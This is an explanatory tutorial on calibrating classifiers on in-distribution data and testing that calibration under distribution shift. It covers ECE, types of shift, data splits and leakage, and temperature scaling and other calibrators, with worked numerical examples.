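# Calibrating classifiers on in-distribution data and testing calibration under distribution shift

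## What calibration is and how the test works

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as the animal in a photo or the disease on an X-ray. Most classifiers also output a probability for the class they pick, called their confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier makes a thousand predictions at 80% confidence and about 800 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

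Many classifiers are overconfident or underconfident after training. Engineers can correct this with a calibrator, a function fitted after training that turns the model's scores into better probabilities. They usually fit it on held-out data similar to the training data, because those are the data they have. People then use the classifier on data that differ, such as another hospital's scans or next year's messages. To test whether the correction still works on such data, researchers commonly fit the calibrator on data like the training data, freeze it, and measure calibration on data that have changed.

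### From scores to confidence

A neural network doesn't produce probabilities directly. It computes one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a network with $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a photo gets a logit of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

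Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to 1, so a confidence of 0.67 in "cat" doesn't necessarily mean that 67% of such photos show cats. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction or the network's accuracy. Because confidence can change independently of accuracy, raw confidences can be unreliable, but a calibrator can also adjust them without changing the predicted class.

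### Calibration and its usual measure

The definition that most later work uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

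The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of inputs and labels, so it can change when that distribution changes, even if the classifier stays the same. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study language models that grade other models' answers, and they treat calibration as local to a distribution, not as an intrinsic property of the grader. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data.

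Calibration is also different from accuracy. If 10% of patients have a disease, a classifier that outputs "healthy, 90%" for everybody is perfectly calibrated but useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Accuracy* about any predictor that just repeats the base rate. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but always reports 70% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. It is underconfident, while a classifier whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident.

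Whether to expect overconfidence or underconfidence has changed over time. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same image dataset. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but clearly overconfident. For some years, it was fair to say that neural networks were generally overconfident. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on in-distribution data, so it is safer to measure the direction of miscalibration than to assume it.

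Nobody can check the definition exactly, because a finite test set might contain a single prediction at confidence 0.8134. The usual way around this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence (15 is a common number) and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

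Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The term $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those predictions that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Take 100 predictions. The classifier makes 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.05. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 20 right, an accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10. So

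$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07.$$

On average, then, confidence and accuracy differ by 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0, apart from sampling noise. The measured ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, average confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 0.71, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.07. If 28 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right instead of 20, their accuracy would be 0.70, their gap would still be 0.10 and the ECE would still be 0.07. But average confidence minus accuracy would be −0.01, because overconfidence in one bin would nearly cancel underconfidence in the other. Lehmann and colleagues report this signed gap next to the ECE, a practice that takes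 little effort and is worth adopting.

### What it means for the data to change

In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under a distribution shift, the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ differs from the training distribution. It can differ in several ways, with different effects on a classifier.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that trains on photos of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. A cartoon of a cat is still labeled "cat", but the training set contained no cartoons.

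Label shift means that the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, flu patients have the same symptoms as before, but there are many more of them, so a patient with a fever is more likely to have flu.

Conditional shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the same patient with the same symptoms can get a different label. Moving a cutoff has the same effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that if doctors lower the blood pressure that counts as high, some people become positive cases without any change in their bodies. Conditional shift is often called "concept shift", including in the textbook. It can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If everybody agreed tomorrow to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats",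 the pictures would look the same and only the labels would change.

Real shifts usually mix several types of change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, use a chest X-ray task in which the scanner, the patient population and the share of sick patients all change at once. Researchers often blur an image or add noise to it and call the result covariate shift, because the label hasn't changed. Lehmann and colleagues, who add simulated cloud to satellite images, call this covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered from the image. Under thick enough cloud, a forest and a lake both become the same white square, and the probability of "forest" given that square is very different from what it was for the clear image.

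Under all of these shifts, every input still has a correct label on the model's list. This can be true even for quite new kinds of input. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) describes a classifier that learns "vehicle" from airplanes and cars and "animal" from birds and cats, and then receives ships and deer. A ship is still a vehicle, so one can compare the classifier's accuracy with its confidence. In one of the paper's experiments, with 25 broad categories of ImageNet photos, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

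Calibration in the sense used here can't be measured on inputs that belong to none of the classes, because every possible answer is wrong and accuracy is zero whatever the network's confidence. One can still check whether the network becomes less sure on such inputs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this by giving photos of house numbers to networks whose only classes were things like cats and trucks, and reporting confidence and entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the classes).

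Papers don't always use different terms for these cases. "Out-of-distribution" can mean either one. In a text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues use "shifted" for posts from ten newsgroups that were not among the model's ten classes. Before believing a calibration figure on shifted data, it's worth checking that the correct labels were among the model's classes.

### The test in five steps

1. Train the classifier on the training set. After this its weights stay fixed.
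2. Fit a calibrator on the calibration set, which consists of labelled in-distribution data held out from training. The most common choice is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number.
3. Freeze the calibrator. Nothing from the shifted data may influence it, and that includes the choice of which calibrator to keep.
4. Measure calibration on an in-distribution test set that played no part in training or fitting.
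5. Measure calibration on one or more shifted test sets, with the same frozen calibrator.

In steps 4 and 5, measure the uncalibrated classifier as well.

Lehmann and colleagues, for example, trained a simple linear classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image encoders, for four satellite and aerial image datasets. For each dataset they held back 400 clean images to fit the temperature. On the smallest of the four, this left 2,600 images for training, with another 1,000 for testing. They fitted the temperature once and kept it fixed while they measured calibration on clean test images and on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They did this because someone who deploys such a system usually has no corrupted images when fitting the calibrator. Refitting the temperature on cloudy images would instead measure how well one can do with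 labelled data from the new conditions.

Without the in-distribution measurement in step 4, a bad result on shifted data is hard to interpret. The shift may have broken the calibrator, or the calibrator may never have worked, because of a bug or because the calibration set was too small.

The uncalibrated baseline shows whether a calibrator helps or harms on shifted data, which the calibrator's own ECE can't show. Suppose the ECE with a calibrator is 0.02 on familiar data and 0.12 on shifted data. If the uncalibrated model has an ECE of 0.15 on the same shifted data, the calibrator is still helping a little, but if the uncalibrated figure is 0.09, the calibrator is doing harm. Hekler and colleagues found such harm in an image model named EVA, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 over the uncalibrated model's under the most severe image corruptions.

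The test grew out of a gap in earlier work. Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that training, validation and test data share one distribution when they evaluated calibrators. Temperature scaling did very well under that assumption, cutting the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on one dataset. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether good calibration on in-distribution data carries over to shifted data, and found that it usually doesn't. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that most of the field still evaluated new methods only on in-distribution data for a long time afterward.

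### Why it matters

Some uses of confidence scores don't need calibration. If a reviewer can check 50 cases a day and takes the 50 with the lowest scores, only the order of the scores matters. Afrin and Shihab note that a calibrator that maps a single score through a strictly increasing function doesn't change this order. Such a calibrator therefore can't improve a bad ranking, and a model can rank cases perfectly even when its probabilities are very inaccurate.

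Calibration matters when someone acts on the predicted probability itself. In Afrin and Shihab's example, a score such as 0.8 is used to decide whether to accept an answer, send it for review or defer. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system that should refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Medical screening models are often intended for use in new settings. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports calibration for held-out data on the grounds that a screening score is only useful if people can trust its probability at a new centre.

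A clinic might let software clear a scan without human review whenever its confidence in "healthy" is about 95%, accepting about 5 mistakes per 100 cleared scans. Suppose the clinic then buys a new scanner, and accuracy on the scans the software clears drops to 80% while its confidence stays the same. The clinic now makes 20 mistakes per 100. The software still clears as many scans as before, so the clinic can't see the problem in its daily numbers. Someone would have to compare the cleared scans with what later happened to the patients.

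Deferring cases when the classifier is unsure doesn't solve the clinic's problem, because it only catches errors made with low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues tested this approach on their satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% and the classifiers were still overconfident, and setting aside the least confident predictions could not remove the confident mistakes.

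## Choosing the calibration set and the shifted test sets

Labelled data are usually used for model selection as well as for training, calibration and the two kinds of testing. Model selection means choosing among versions of the classifier, such as the same network after 50 or 100 passes through the training data.

Using separate examples for each purpose is cleanest, but labels cost money, so people try to reuse some examples. Most reuse is risky, but model selection and calibration can often share a set, and a shifted test set can include blurred or darkened copies of the clean test images.

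The worst overlap is between the training set and the calibration set. Guo and colleagues point out that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Suppose such a network is right on 99% of its training images and 80% of new ones. A calibrator fitted on the training images will push confidence toward 99%, leaving the network badly overconfident on new images.

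### One validation set for two jobs

Guo and colleagues note that the held-out set used to tune hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) can also be used for calibration. Su and colleagues use one held-out set of images both to select the model and to fit the calibrator.

If a team uses the same validation cases to choose a classifier and fit its calibrator, the calibrator can be fitted to an accuracy that is too high, because the chosen classifier may have scored well partly by chance. Suppose the team trains 30 versions of a classifier, each of which would get 80% of new cases right, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 1,600 validation cases. Each version's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the versions made independent errors, the best would score about 82%, and the calibrator would match confidence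 to roughly that accuracy instead of the true 80%. The overestimate would be about 4 points with 400 cases and about half a point with 23,000. In practice, versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the overestimate smaller.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, used the same 16% of the data in each of 196 datasets to choose among 30 random hyperparameter configurations, to decide when to stop training and to fit the calibrator. They selected models by their loss after temperature scaling. Computing that loss on the same examples used to fit the temperature worked as well as cross-validation, which scores only examples left out of the fit, perhaps because temperature scaling fits a single number. They warn that more flexible calibrators overfit more easily. The result is reassuring about temperature scaling, although it isn't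 a comparison with a completely separate calibration set.

Using the same validation set for model selection and calibration is reasonable when the calibrator has one or two parameters, the set has thousands of cases and the team compares a modest number of models. With a flexible calibrator, a few hundred cases or hundreds of candidate models, it is worth setting aside a separate calibration set. In either case, neither step can use the in-distribution test set, because the team needs it to detect an over-optimistic calibrator.

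Many public datasets have a training set and a test set but no validation set. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the drawbacks of taking calibration examples from either one. If researchers take them from the training set, they can't compare the resulting model directly with models trained on the full set. If they take them from the test set, fewer test examples remain and the measurements get noisier. The paper splits the test set randomly in half, evaluates each half using the temperature fitted on the other, and averages the results over five such splits. The same method can be used for corrupted images, as long as the temperature for the corrupted images in one half is fitted on the clean images in the other.

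An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Some people hold out a different slice of the data for each model, so that every example helps to train most of them. But then no example is new to the whole ensemble, so none is left for calibrating the averaged prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, propose held-out sets that partly overlap between models, as a compromise between sharing validation data and training on as much data as possible.

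### How leakage happens

Leakage means using the same examples, or close variants of them, for two purposes that should be separate. It can easily happen with corrupted test sets because researchers usually build them from images that already have another use.

Hekler and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. They randomly split its 50,000 validation photos, using 10% for calibration and 90% for testing. Their corrupted data came from ImageNet-C, which contains copies of the same validation photos under 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Each of the 5,000 calibration photos therefore has 95 corrupted copies, and they left all 475,000 of these copies out of the test.

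Keeping the copies would have filled a tenth of each corrupted test set with photos already used to fit the calibrator. The effect would probably be tiny for temperature scaling, because its single parameter can't fit 5,000 photos individually. But a flexible calibrator can adapt to individual examples, and leaving the copies out has almost no downside. Corrupted copies of training images would do more damage, because the network itself was trained on the originals.

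Two examples can also be nearly the same without being copies. A patient may have six chest X-rays from one hospital stay. If four are in the training set and two are in the calibration set, the network may classify those two correctly because they resemble the four it was trained on. The calibrator then fits an inflated accuracy, and confidence will be too high for new patients. Roschewitz and colleagues divided CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, by patient, so all images of one person are in the same set. Frames from one video, neighbouring satellite tiles and spam messages from one template also need to be kept together.

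The safest procedure is to give every original a group identifier (the patient, the video, the template), assign whole groups to roles, and save the list of assignments before cropping, corrupting or augmenting anything. Su and colleagues store their exact partition in a file that others can regenerate from a random seed. With such a list, a line or two of code can check whether any identifier occurs in two roles.

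### Where shifted data come from

The easiest way to get a shifted test set is to corrupt images artificially. ImageNet-C includes fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, and its images keep their original labels. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies the idea to models that label every pixel of a street scene. It fits the calibrators on clean images and tests them on images with added noise, blur, brightness changes, compression or fog. The pixel labels stay the same, whereas photos taken in real fog would need every pixel labelled again. But corruptions don't add new objects, places or class frequencies, and they cause little shift if the model was trained on images with the same blur or noise.

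ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photos collected later than ImageNet's, following the original sampling protocol. Testing on it shows whether a result holds when the same procedure is repeated, and the changes in the data are natural. But nobody controlled what changed, so it's hard to say what caused a drop in calibration.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photos that its makers chose because ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified them. Selecting photos this way can make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look overconfident. If such a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, 900 of them are right. On a test set containing only the other 100, it is 90% confident and always wrong. A ResNet-50 is therefore almost bound to look overconfident on ImageNet-A, and networks that make similar mistakes will too, to a lesser degree. ImageNet-A is a useful stress test, but it can't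 show how well calibrated a model will be on ordinary new photos. A shifted test set built from user complaints has the same problem.

BREEDS tests classifiers on new subtypes of familiar classes. In its Living-17 task, which has 17 broad classes of living things, the classifier trains on two subtypes of each class and the shifted test set contains two others. The photos look normal, so the shift is in content, not image quality. But BREEDS takes its subtypes from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on the subtypes that are meant to be new. Su and colleagues start from random weights in their main experiments. To try an ImageNet-pretrained network, they switch to another dataset, whose new subtypes lie outside those 1,000 classes.

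Test sets with real changes of place or equipment come closest to actual use. WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, includes tissue images from five hospitals, three for training and two for shifted testing, and wildlife-camera photos from new locations. Roschewitz and colleagues use mammograms from one scanner for training and from other scanners for testing. Such data rarely include many independent changes. The fifth hospital in WILDS supplies 85,054 images, but they all reflect one hospital's way of preparing tissue, so they reveal little about calibration at a sixth hospital.

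For tabular data, researchers can create a shifted test set by randomising features. Ovadia and colleagues used 37 million examples from the advertising company Criteo, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, to predict clicks on ads. They gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random new one, and a higher probability made the shift stronger. This roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time, but it changes each feature independently, whereas real categories often change together, as when a website closes.

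### Varying the strength and the kind of shift

If the shifted test sets use only one strength of shift, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of strength. The harm that Hekler and colleagues found in EVA appeared at severities 4 and 5, so a test at severity 1 alone would not have shown it. Testing a range of strengths that includes zero also helps catch bugs, because at strength zero the corruption code should reproduce the clean result exactly.

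However, severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions, since level 3 fog and level 3 blur can lower accuracy by very different amounts. To compare corruptions with new subtypes fairly, Su and colleagues estimated the strength at which each corruption lowers accuracy as much as the new subtypes do. On one dataset of plants and animals, where new species lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, they could make this comparison for only 3 of 15 corruptions. Most corruptions lowered accuracy by more than that even at severity 1, so the lowest severity level can be harsher than a realistic change.

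Two shifts that reduce accuracy equally can affect calibration differently. In the same comparison, corruptions lowered the network's confidence by 17 points on average and new subtypes by only 10. A calibrator can therefore look robust under blur and still fail on new subtypes. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions don't always hold for realistic shifts. A sensible minimum is one set of graded corruptions and one natural shift that resembles the intended use. If new subtypes are likely to appear, it's also worth holding some subtypes out of training to test on.

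### Checking what has changed

A description such as "new hospital" doesn't specify whether the data contain covariate shift, label shift or conditional shift, which have different remedies. Label shift is the easiest to look for, because it only requires counting the examples in each class. Roschewitz and colleagues list a change in class frequencies for four of their eight datasets, always together with another change.

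To check whether the inputs have changed, one can train a small classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference, although a stronger classifier might. If it does better than chance, the inputs have changed, but label shift alone can cause this. For example, a hospital with more sick patients has more images of sick lungs. Repeating the comparison using only healthy patients rules out label shift as the explanation.

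Conditional shift is harder to identify, because doing so requires comparable labeled inputs from both distributions. One approach is to have the same panel of doctors label a random sample of images from each hospital without knowing which hospital an image came from. Suppose the panel agrees with the first hospital's labels but labels many images healthy that the second hospital labeled sick. If the second hospital's images are no harder to read, that hospital probably uses a lower threshold for disease.

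Refitting the calibrator with more weight on the calibration examples that resemble the shifted data may not fix calibration. Conditional shift is one possible cause, but reweighting also fails when the calibration set has no examples like the shifted ones, or when the estimated weights are poor. Afrin and Shihab decline to infer conditional shift from one failed attempt.

Artificial shifts need checking too. Imagine that people click on 40% of ads from site A and 10% of ads from site B, with equal traffic. Someone now picks half of the examples at random and replaces their site with A or B by a coin flip. Of the examples that now say "A", 75% really came from A, so their click rate is

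$$0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.325.$$

The probability of a click given "A" has fallen from 40% to 32.5%. That is a conditional shift, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The overall click rate is still 25%, so counting the examples in each class would not reveal the shift.

### No tuning on shifted data

The ban on using shifted data also applies to choosing the training settings, the model version and the severities to report, because the shifted test sets stand in for a change that nobody can foresee. If a team tries ten calibrators and keeps the one that does best on hospital B, its result there measures calibration under a change the team has prepared for, and results at hospital C may be quite different.

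Roschewitz and colleagues followed this rule when they set the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two training techniques that discourage overconfidence. They chose the values (0.05 and 0.1) that gave the best average calibration on in-distribution data and used them for all datasets and experiments, because the shifted test set would not be available in advance. Tuning separately on each shifted set would probably have made the results look better.

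Some of their calibrators also use unrelated outlier data, meaning inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. They were less strict in choosing how much of this data to use. They compared amounts by calibration on both in-distribution and shifted data, then settled on about 10% of the size of the calibration set. Using one value for all eight datasets leaves little room for overfitting, but they still chose it after seeing the shifted results. Public benchmarks weaken the rule in a similar way, since earlier results on them influence which methods people try.

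A team that needs shifted data during development can develop on one kind of shift, such as blur, and test on another, such as data from a new hospital. It can also fit an oracle calibrator on labelled data from the shifted distribution, as a reference for what was achievable. That calibrator needs examples that are not in the shifted test set, and its result belongs in a separate column.

### A worked split

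Suppose hospital A wants a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has labelled X-rays from 20,000 patients, all from one scanner, and 10% of the patients have pneumonia. It also has X-rays from a scanner it bought the following year. Hospital B, where 20% of patients have pneumonia, has agreed to share some of its X-rays.

| Role | Source | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hospital A, old scanner | 13,000 |
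| Model selection | Hospital A, old scanner | 2,000 |
| Calibration | Hospital A, old scanner | 2,000 |
| In-distribution test | Hospital A, old scanner | 3,000 |
| Shifted test: corruptions | The same 3,000 test patients, with 3 distortions at 5 strengths | 3,000 (45,000 images) |
| Shifted test: more disease | A subset of the same test patients | 1,500 |
| Shifted test: new scanner | Hospital A, following year | 1,500 |
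| Shifted test: new hospital | Hospital B | 2,000 |
| Oracle calibrator | Hospital B | 1,000 |

Each patient outside the training set contributes one original X-ray. The team removes any patient from the new-scanner and hospital B data who already appears among the 20,000. It takes hospital B's patients in the order they arrived, because a sample of the cases that doctors found difficult would have the same flaw as ImageNet-A.

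The "more disease" set keeps all 300 test patients with pneumonia and a random 1,200 of the 2,700 without it, which raises the pneumonia rate to hospital B's 20% and changes nothing else. If calibration is good on this set and bad at hospital B, the pneumonia rate alone doesn't explain the problem. The team would then look at the new-scanner results and compare how the two hospitals assign labels.

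The 2,000 calibration patients are more than temperature scaling usually needs (Lehmann and colleagues used 400 images), which makes it possible to try a more flexible calibrator. A hospital with only 4,000 labelled patients could train on 2,800, use one set of 400 for both model selection and temperature scaling, and keep 800 for the in-distribution test. Because the shared set is so small, the hospital should compare only a few models.

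## Fitting the calibrator

Fitting a calibrator is cheap because the classifier's weights stay fixed. A team runs the classifier over the calibration set once, saves the logits and the correct labels, and works from that file. If the classifier outputs only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the logits, since softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. (A probability of exactly 0 needs a tiny floor first.)

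### Temperature scaling

With a temperature $T > 0$, temperature scaling gives class $k$ the probability

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $T$ grows, the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$.

Suppose a photo has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing all logits by the same positive number can't change which one is largest, so the prediction is still "cat" and accuracy stays the same.

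The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. The log loss, also called the negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\ln q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. In the example, the photo's loss at $T = 1$ is 0.17 if it shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog. At $T = 2$ the losses are 0.46 and 1.46. Raising the temperature increases the loss a little on each correct prediction and reduces it more on each confident mistake, so the best $T$ depends on how common such mistakes are.

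If 100 calibration photos had these same logits, and 63 showed cats, 23 dogs and 14 horses, the log loss would be 1.05 at $T = 1$, 0.90 at $T = 2$ and 0.93 at $T = 3$. The minimum is almost exactly at $T = 2$, where the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies. In a real calibration set, the logits differ from photo to photo and the same temperature is applied to all of them, so the match is only approximate.

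The fitting takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen classifier on the calibration set with the same preprocessing as in later use, and save the logits and labels.
2. Write $\alpha = 1/T$ and choose a wide range for it, such as 0.02 to 10. The log loss is convex in $\alpha$, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.
3. At the middle of the range, compute two averages over the calibration set: the logit of the correct class, and the mean of all logits weighted by their current probabilities. If the second average is larger, the model is too confident and $\alpha$ must go down. If it is smaller, $\alpha$ must go up.
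4. Keep the half of the range that contains the answer, and repeat until the range is very narrow. Then $T = 1/\alpha$.

In the cat example both averages are 3.12 at $T = 2$, so the search would stop there. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibrators, uses this kind of bisection search. A grid search also works. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of reasoning models that can decline to answer, tries 311 temperatures spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 50, and keeps $T = 1$ if the log loss hardly varies across them. Minimising the ECE directly is less attractive, because the ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses the edge of a bin.

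### Other standard calibrators

In the table, $K$ is the number of classes, $z$ is a logit and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns a single score into a probability.

| Calibrator | Calibrated output | Fitting loss | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\text{softmax}(z/T)$ | Log loss | 1 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | $w_1\,\text{softmax}(z/T) + w_2\,\text{softmax}(z) + w_3/K$ | Log loss | 3 ($T$ and two free weights) |
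| Platt scaling (two classes) | $\sigma(az + b)$ | Log loss | 2 |
| Vector scaling | $\text{softmax}(a_k z_k + b_k)$ | Log loss | $2K$ |
| Matrix scaling | $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$ | Log loss | $K^2 + K$ |
| Histogram binning | Share of positives in the score's bin | Squared error | 1 per bin |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing step function of the score | Squared error | 1 per step |
| Spline calibration | Slope of a smooth curve of cumulative accuracy | Squared error | Usually a handful |

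Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Platt scaling has a slope $a$, which plays the same role as $1/T$, and an offset $b$, which moves every prediction toward one of the two classes. Berta and colleagues also tried a version modelled on the software library scikit-learn, which applies Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits. On 13 two-class image tasks, it improved the Brier score (a squared-error loss for probabilities) by about a third as much as the version with logits.

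Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and offset. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the score of another, which could help if, say, a high "wolf" logit often means that the animal is a husky.

Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by score. If 200 examples score between 0.8 and 0.9 and 150 of them are positive, every future score in that bin becomes 0.75. Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It sorts the examples by score, starts with each label (0 or 1) as its own block, and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average. Five examples with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get the outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Outputs of 0 and 1 are dangerous because a single example with the opposite label makes the log loss infinite.

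"Spline calibration" can mean two methods. The one in the table comes from *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020). It sorts the calibration examples by confidence, plots the running total of correct predictions as a share of all examples, and fits a smooth cubic curve with six control points to that plot. The slope of the curve estimates the accuracy at each confidence level. For example, if the total rises by 8% of the examples over a stretch containing 10% of them, accuracy in that stretch is 80%. The other method fits a smooth curve directly from scores to probabilities, with a penalty for bending. CalArena includes both and uses the name "Spline" for the second.

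The binning, isotonic and spline methods handle one score at a time. With more than two classes, a team can use the one-versus-rest approach, fitting a separate function for each class against all the others and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The team can instead fit a single function to the top class's confidence, as Gupta and colleagues do in their main experiments. This keeps the predicted class but gives no calibrated probabilities for the other classes.

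### What a calibrator can change

Temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling preserve the predicted class, but the ensemble version can produce a tie if it puts all its weight on the uniform distribution. Vector scaling, matrix scaling, one-versus-rest methods and Platt scaling can change the predicted class. For example, Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ changes a logit of 0.5 to −0.5, which lowers the probability of disease from 0.62 to 0.38.

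The ranking of examples by confidence is a separate matter. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so a temperature can't reorder examples. With three or more classes it can. Compare the photo with logits (4, 2, 1) to one with logits (4, 2.4, −6):

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| (4, 2.4, −6) | 0.83 | 0.69 |

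The order flips because a higher temperature gives more probability to all the losing classes, and the second photo has only one likely class besides "cat". In practice, these changes in order tend to be small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. A team that cares mainly about ranking can tune the temperature for it, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes, but there is no reason to expect the resulting $T$ to give calibrated probabilities.

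Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of examples by their probability of disease. It can still reorder them by confidence, because the offset makes "sick" predictions more confident and "healthy" ones less so, or the reverse. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores but often makes them equal. Histogram binning produces even more ties, and it can assign a lower probability to a bin of higher scores. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning made confidence worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, probably because it reduced a continuous score to about ten values.

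None of these calibrators adds information about the input, because they use only the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident both on sharp photos, where it is right 90% of the time, and on blurry ones, where it is right 70%. If the two kinds are equally common and their logits look the same, the classifier is already calibrated at 80%, and no function of the logits can separate them. Berta and colleagues show that, in general, a calibrator can remove calibration error but can't reduce refinement error, which is the loss that remains after perfect recalibration. It can increase refinement error by mapping different scores to the same output. Vector or matrix scaling sometimes raises accuracy a little by correcting a classifier that favours some classes, but the information needed for this was already in the logits.

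### Simple or flexible

A flexible calibrator can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more data. Guo and colleagues used matrix scaling to calibrate the same type of 110-layer network on two image datasets, with 5,000 calibration images each. With 10 classes, matrix scaling has 110 parameters, and it lowered the ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, about two per calibration image, and it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. On ImageNet, where it would have about a million parameters, the fit didn't converge.

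Vector scaling did nearly as well as temperature scaling on the 100-class dataset, with a calibration error of 1.3%, because its fitted slopes were almost identical across classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that these networks' miscalibration was simple enough for one number to correct.

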